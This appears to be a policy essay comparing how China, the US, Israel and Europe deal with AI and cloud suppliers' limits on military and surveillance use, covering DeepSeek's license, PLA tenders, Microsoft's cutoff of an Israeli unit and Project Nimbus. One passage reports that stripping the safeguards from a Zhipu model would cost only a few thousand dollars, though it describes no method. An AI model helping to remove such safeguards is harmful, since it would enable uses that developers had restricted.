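Chinese models have technical safeguards, but the government requires many of them and decides what they are for. In Washington, by contrast, Hegseth objected to limits that a company had chosen. The Chinese rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't restrict an army running a model on its own network. They also protect privacy and forbid discrimination, but they don't give developers grounds to turn away a security agency.

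### DeepSeek's ban on military use

DeepSeek's old license restricted military use more broadly than anything Anthropic asked of the Pentagon. Users agreed not to use DeepSeek's models "For military use in any way", as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Anyone who released an adapted version had to pass on at least the same restrictions, according to DeepSeek's FAQ.

The clause was probably boilerplate. DeepSeek said its restrictions followed "prevailing open-source model licensing practices" and, unlike Anthropic, never presented its ban as a matter of principle. It dropped the restrictions in January 2025, when it released R1 under the MIT license, a standard license that allows any use. Many other Chinese developers adopted similarly permissive licenses that year, according to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models. Regardless of what the army wanted, the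 companies had a commercial reason to choose a simple license, because it helps a model spread among programmers abroad.

In 2026 some leading Chinese developers made their licenses more restrictive again, mostly to earn money. Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to the model or fine-tune it for others to sign a commercial agreement. MiniMax wants an agreement from users of its M3 model whose revenue is above a certain level, and it also prohibits some uses.

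A developer has little chance of enforcing its license against an army. Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), citing the House investigation, reports that in May 2026 the PLA asked for DeepSeek, Kimi, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models to run on an internal network with no internet access. None of the four developers could see how the PLA used its model on such a network, much as Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Anthropic can still withhold its next model, but a developer that publishes its weights gives up that option.

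The House Homeland Security Committee points out that a company can also download a model, adapt it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from. It found that removing the safeguards from the newest model by Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, would cost only a few thousand dollars in computing.

American developers' terms of use have not stopped the PLA either. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA and Chinese defense firms had very likely also built intelligence tools on models from Meta and OpenAI. Such terms restrain the Pentagon more than the PLA, as did Meta's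 old ban on military use of Llama.

### What the Chinese army is buying

The best figures on the PLA's suppliers predate the DeepSeek boom. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards to 1,560 organizations in 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and institutions with long ties to the military still held 11 of the top 15 places. But of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts, close to three-quarters reported no state ownership. The paper could not determine how much of that was due to military-civil fusion.

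In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of PLA documents from a six-month period that asked for tools built on DeepSeek. Reuters counted only about a dozen such tenders in 2025 (Taiwan News) and could not verify all of those that Cheung had seen (Taipei Times, 2025). Both numbers are tiny for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. But many purchases are presumably secret, so public notices may understate demand.

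The House investigators found requests in several areas:

- In October 2024, the PLA wanted Zhipu's GLM models for an office network.
- In January 2026, it sought servers for a command system that would support development with Qwen and DeepSeek.
- In early July it asked for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records.
- About a week later it specified DeepSeek for a cyber training facility, where the model was to support "intelligent attack".

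These notices show what the PLA wanted to buy. The investigators did not identify a live operation in which it had used DeepSeek.

Private companies won most of the contracts that Cheung and Lau studied, but DeepSeek itself is usually not the seller. One of the biggest contracts went to 100 Trust, a hardware company that builds its systems around Huawei chips. The PLA pays such a company to install and adapt a model that anyone can download, so the model's developer may have no part in the deal and no chance to object.

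The House committees reported one possible direct link between a PLA cyber intelligence unit and Zhipu. People associated with the unit visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the two, but did not say what anyone discussed.

Some PLA experts worry about AI's reliability, as Anthropic did. Cheung and Lau cite researchers at a Chinese army academy who found that DeepSeek's R1 was too large for small unmanned vehicles, while the more compact V3 sometimes produced high-risk tactical advice, such as "over-aggressive target assignments". Even institutions that favor using DeepSeek want it to pass military testing and remain under human authority. In China this caution comes from inside the military, which can overrule it, but it suggests that Anthropic's doubts about autonomous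 weapons were not just the moral objections of one American company.

Chinese police are testing DeepSeek, including in video systems that analyze faces and crowds. Most of these projects are pilots, and officers mainly use the model to draft documents. No Chinese developer is known to have publicly refused such work. Refusing in public can be ruinous in China, so the lack of known refusals does not show that every company is willing.

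### Where companies and the state want different things

Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, resisted for years giving officials its data on consumers' loans. In October 2020 Ma publicly criticized China's financial regulators. Within two weeks they halted Ant's initial public offering, which would have been the largest in history. By the following September the company was giving the central bank data from its main consumer credit service. Chinese companies can therefore have interests of their own and defend them for a while, but no court could protect Ant as Judge Lin protected Anthropic.

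Chinese AI developers have a commercial reason to keep some distance from the PLA, because a company that hopes to sell abroad loses customers when it looks like an arm of the Chinese state. Zhipu is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to it. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, partly because Chinese authorities might be able to access data on the company's servers (ChinaTechNews' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026)).

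The Chinese government evidently doesn't count on the loyalty of its AI developers. By May 2026, leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). In September, the South Korean news site iNews24, citing Bloomberg, reported that the requirement now covered the spouses and children of some executives.

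That month the government also began enforcing rules that let it stop people from leaving the country if they break technology export regulations or endanger "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials could easily interpret such vague terms broadly.

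China has exercised control over an AI developer even after it moved its headquarters abroad. In December 2025, Meta paid more than $2 billion for Manus, a maker of AI agents with Chinese origins and headquarters in Singapore. Chinese authorities ordered the companies to undo the deal on national security grounds, and Manus became independent again in August 2026 (ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026)).

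These controls may protect Chinese technology from spies and foreign recruiters, but they make it riskier for a talented researcher to build a company in China. Computing power is a more immediate limit. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* notes that DeepSeek and other labs trained many of the models the PLA wants on American-designed chips. When chips are scarce, a lab that builds a custom system for the PLA has fewer left for its next general model.

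Beijing's own policy could also reduce its easy access to models. It has reportedly considered restricting foreigners' access to the most advanced Chinese models. If labs stopped publishing their weights, the PLA would have to ask the labs for new versions, and their cooperation would matter much more than it does now.

### Microsoft, Nimbus and Israel

Israel is not a great power, but its military has fought on several fronts since October 2023 and relies on American cloud companies. In August 2025, the *Guardian* reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of civilians' phone calls, collected through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank.

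Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians in any country, whereas Anthropic's ban covered only Americans. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith (2025), announced on September 25 that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit in Israel's defense ministry. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

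Microsoft would probably not have acted without the press. It promises not to read its customers' content, so its reviewers looked only at its own business records, such as bills and emails. Smith thanked the *Guardian* for finding sources with information that Microsoft could not get itself. Microsoft employees had also protested, and The New Arab reports that a dozen lost their jobs or were arrested over the protests.

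Unlike Anthropic, Microsoft could cut off a military customer during a war, because it ran the services on its own servers. Officials who want to guard against a supplier's moral objections should therefore worry at least as much about cloud services as about contract terms.

The cutoff may not have reduced the surveillance. The Israeli military's Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data center within days of the *Guardian* report, several weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to a request for comment. If the sources were right, Microsoft ended only its own involvement, as Google did when it left Project Maven.

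Israel had already guarded against such a cutoff in its contract with Google and Amazon, which it hired in 2021 for Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion program to move government data to the cloud. According to leaked documents that the *Guardian* described in October 2025, the contract bars the companies from restricting how Israeli agencies, including military and security units, use the services. The Jerusalem Post, summarizing the report, says the companies cannot suspend Israel's access even if Israel violates their terms of use.

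The documents also describe a secret warning system. If a foreign court orders Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbids the company to tell Israel, the company must signal which country it was through coded payments. If even that would be illegal, it must pay 100,000 shekels within 24 hours. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, both companies deny evading any legal obligations. In 2024 Google had said that Israeli ministries using Nimbus agreed to follow its ordinary terms of service. Even if they did, that agreement means little if Google has no right to act on a violation.

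As reported, the Nimbus terms favor the government more than an ordinary "any lawful use" clause does, because Google and Amazon apparently gave up their main remedy for breaches by the customer.

They agreed to this before ChatGPT existed, for a country with under 10 million people, so great-power competition cannot be the reason. Israel feared that foreign courts or protesting employees would interrupt its services, and it had several bidders to choose from. Microsoft also wanted the contract, and the *Guardian* reported that its bid suffered because it refused some of Israel's demands.

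### Europe depends on terms it did not write

European governments buy many of the same American products but have less influence over the companies. These governments also had little to gain from either side in the Pentagon dispute. The surveillance limits that Anthropic and OpenAI sought covered only Americans, so the limits would not stop an American agency from using the models to watch Europeans.

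The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used solely for military, defense or national security purposes and leaves them to national governments. For a European ministry that uses an American model for such work, the developer's usage policy can therefore be stricter than any European statute on AI.

Britain treated Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon partly as a business opportunity. In April 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that British officials were trying to persuade the company to expand in London. A government that hopes to attract a developer has reason to respect its terms, or at least not to threaten it. But there is no sign that Britain promised to accept limits on its own armed forces.

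France had started to reduce its dependence before the dispute. In January its armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use models from Mistral, a French developer, on infrastructure under French control. The models are generally weaker than the best American ones, so France is giving up some quality for a supplier within its own jurisdiction. That jurisdiction also gives France legal power over the supplier, so a French developer might face the kind of pressure that Anthropic faced in Washington.

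For many Europeans, the greater danger is that the American government will use a supplier against them. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in The Hague, had lost access to his Microsoft email after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product. An "any lawful use" clause would not have helped the court, because a supplier must obey its own government's sanctions whatever it has promised a foreign customer.

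### Rivalry, regime type and dependence

A state can override suppliers' terms without being in a great-power rivalry, as Israel did when it obtained some of the strictest known conditions from its suppliers. Rivalry does explain why China pays for models that its companies give away, and why it keeps those companies' staff in the country. China and the United States still use different methods, since Beijing rarely has to argue with a developer in public about a usage policy.

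The kind of government matters most after a company refuses a government's demands. Anthropic could criticize the Pentagon, sue it and keep its civilian customers, though not its military ones. Microsoft's employees could protest, though not without consequences, and foreign journalists could expose what the company had missed. A Chinese developer has none of these protections, and if one has refused the PLA, the public would probably never hear of it. But democratic governments also put pressure on developers. Israel demanded that suppliers give up control, and the Pentagon punished one that would not.

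How much a government depends on particular companies best explains how the two bargain. Israel could insist on its terms when several companies wanted the work, and Unit 8200 could reportedly turn to Amazon when Microsoft objected. European governments have fewer good substitutes, so they mostly accept American terms or pay for weaker models of their own.

The PLA depends on developers for new models, but it does not need their permission to use the ones they have published. The Pentagon can use American companies' open-weight models with the same freedom. However, it wanted unrestricted use of the world's best closed models, which the PLA does not have either. The comparison with China therefore supports the Pentagon's wish to avoid depending on one supplier's permission, but it does not show that Anthropic's two bans left American forces with less freedom than Chinese forces.
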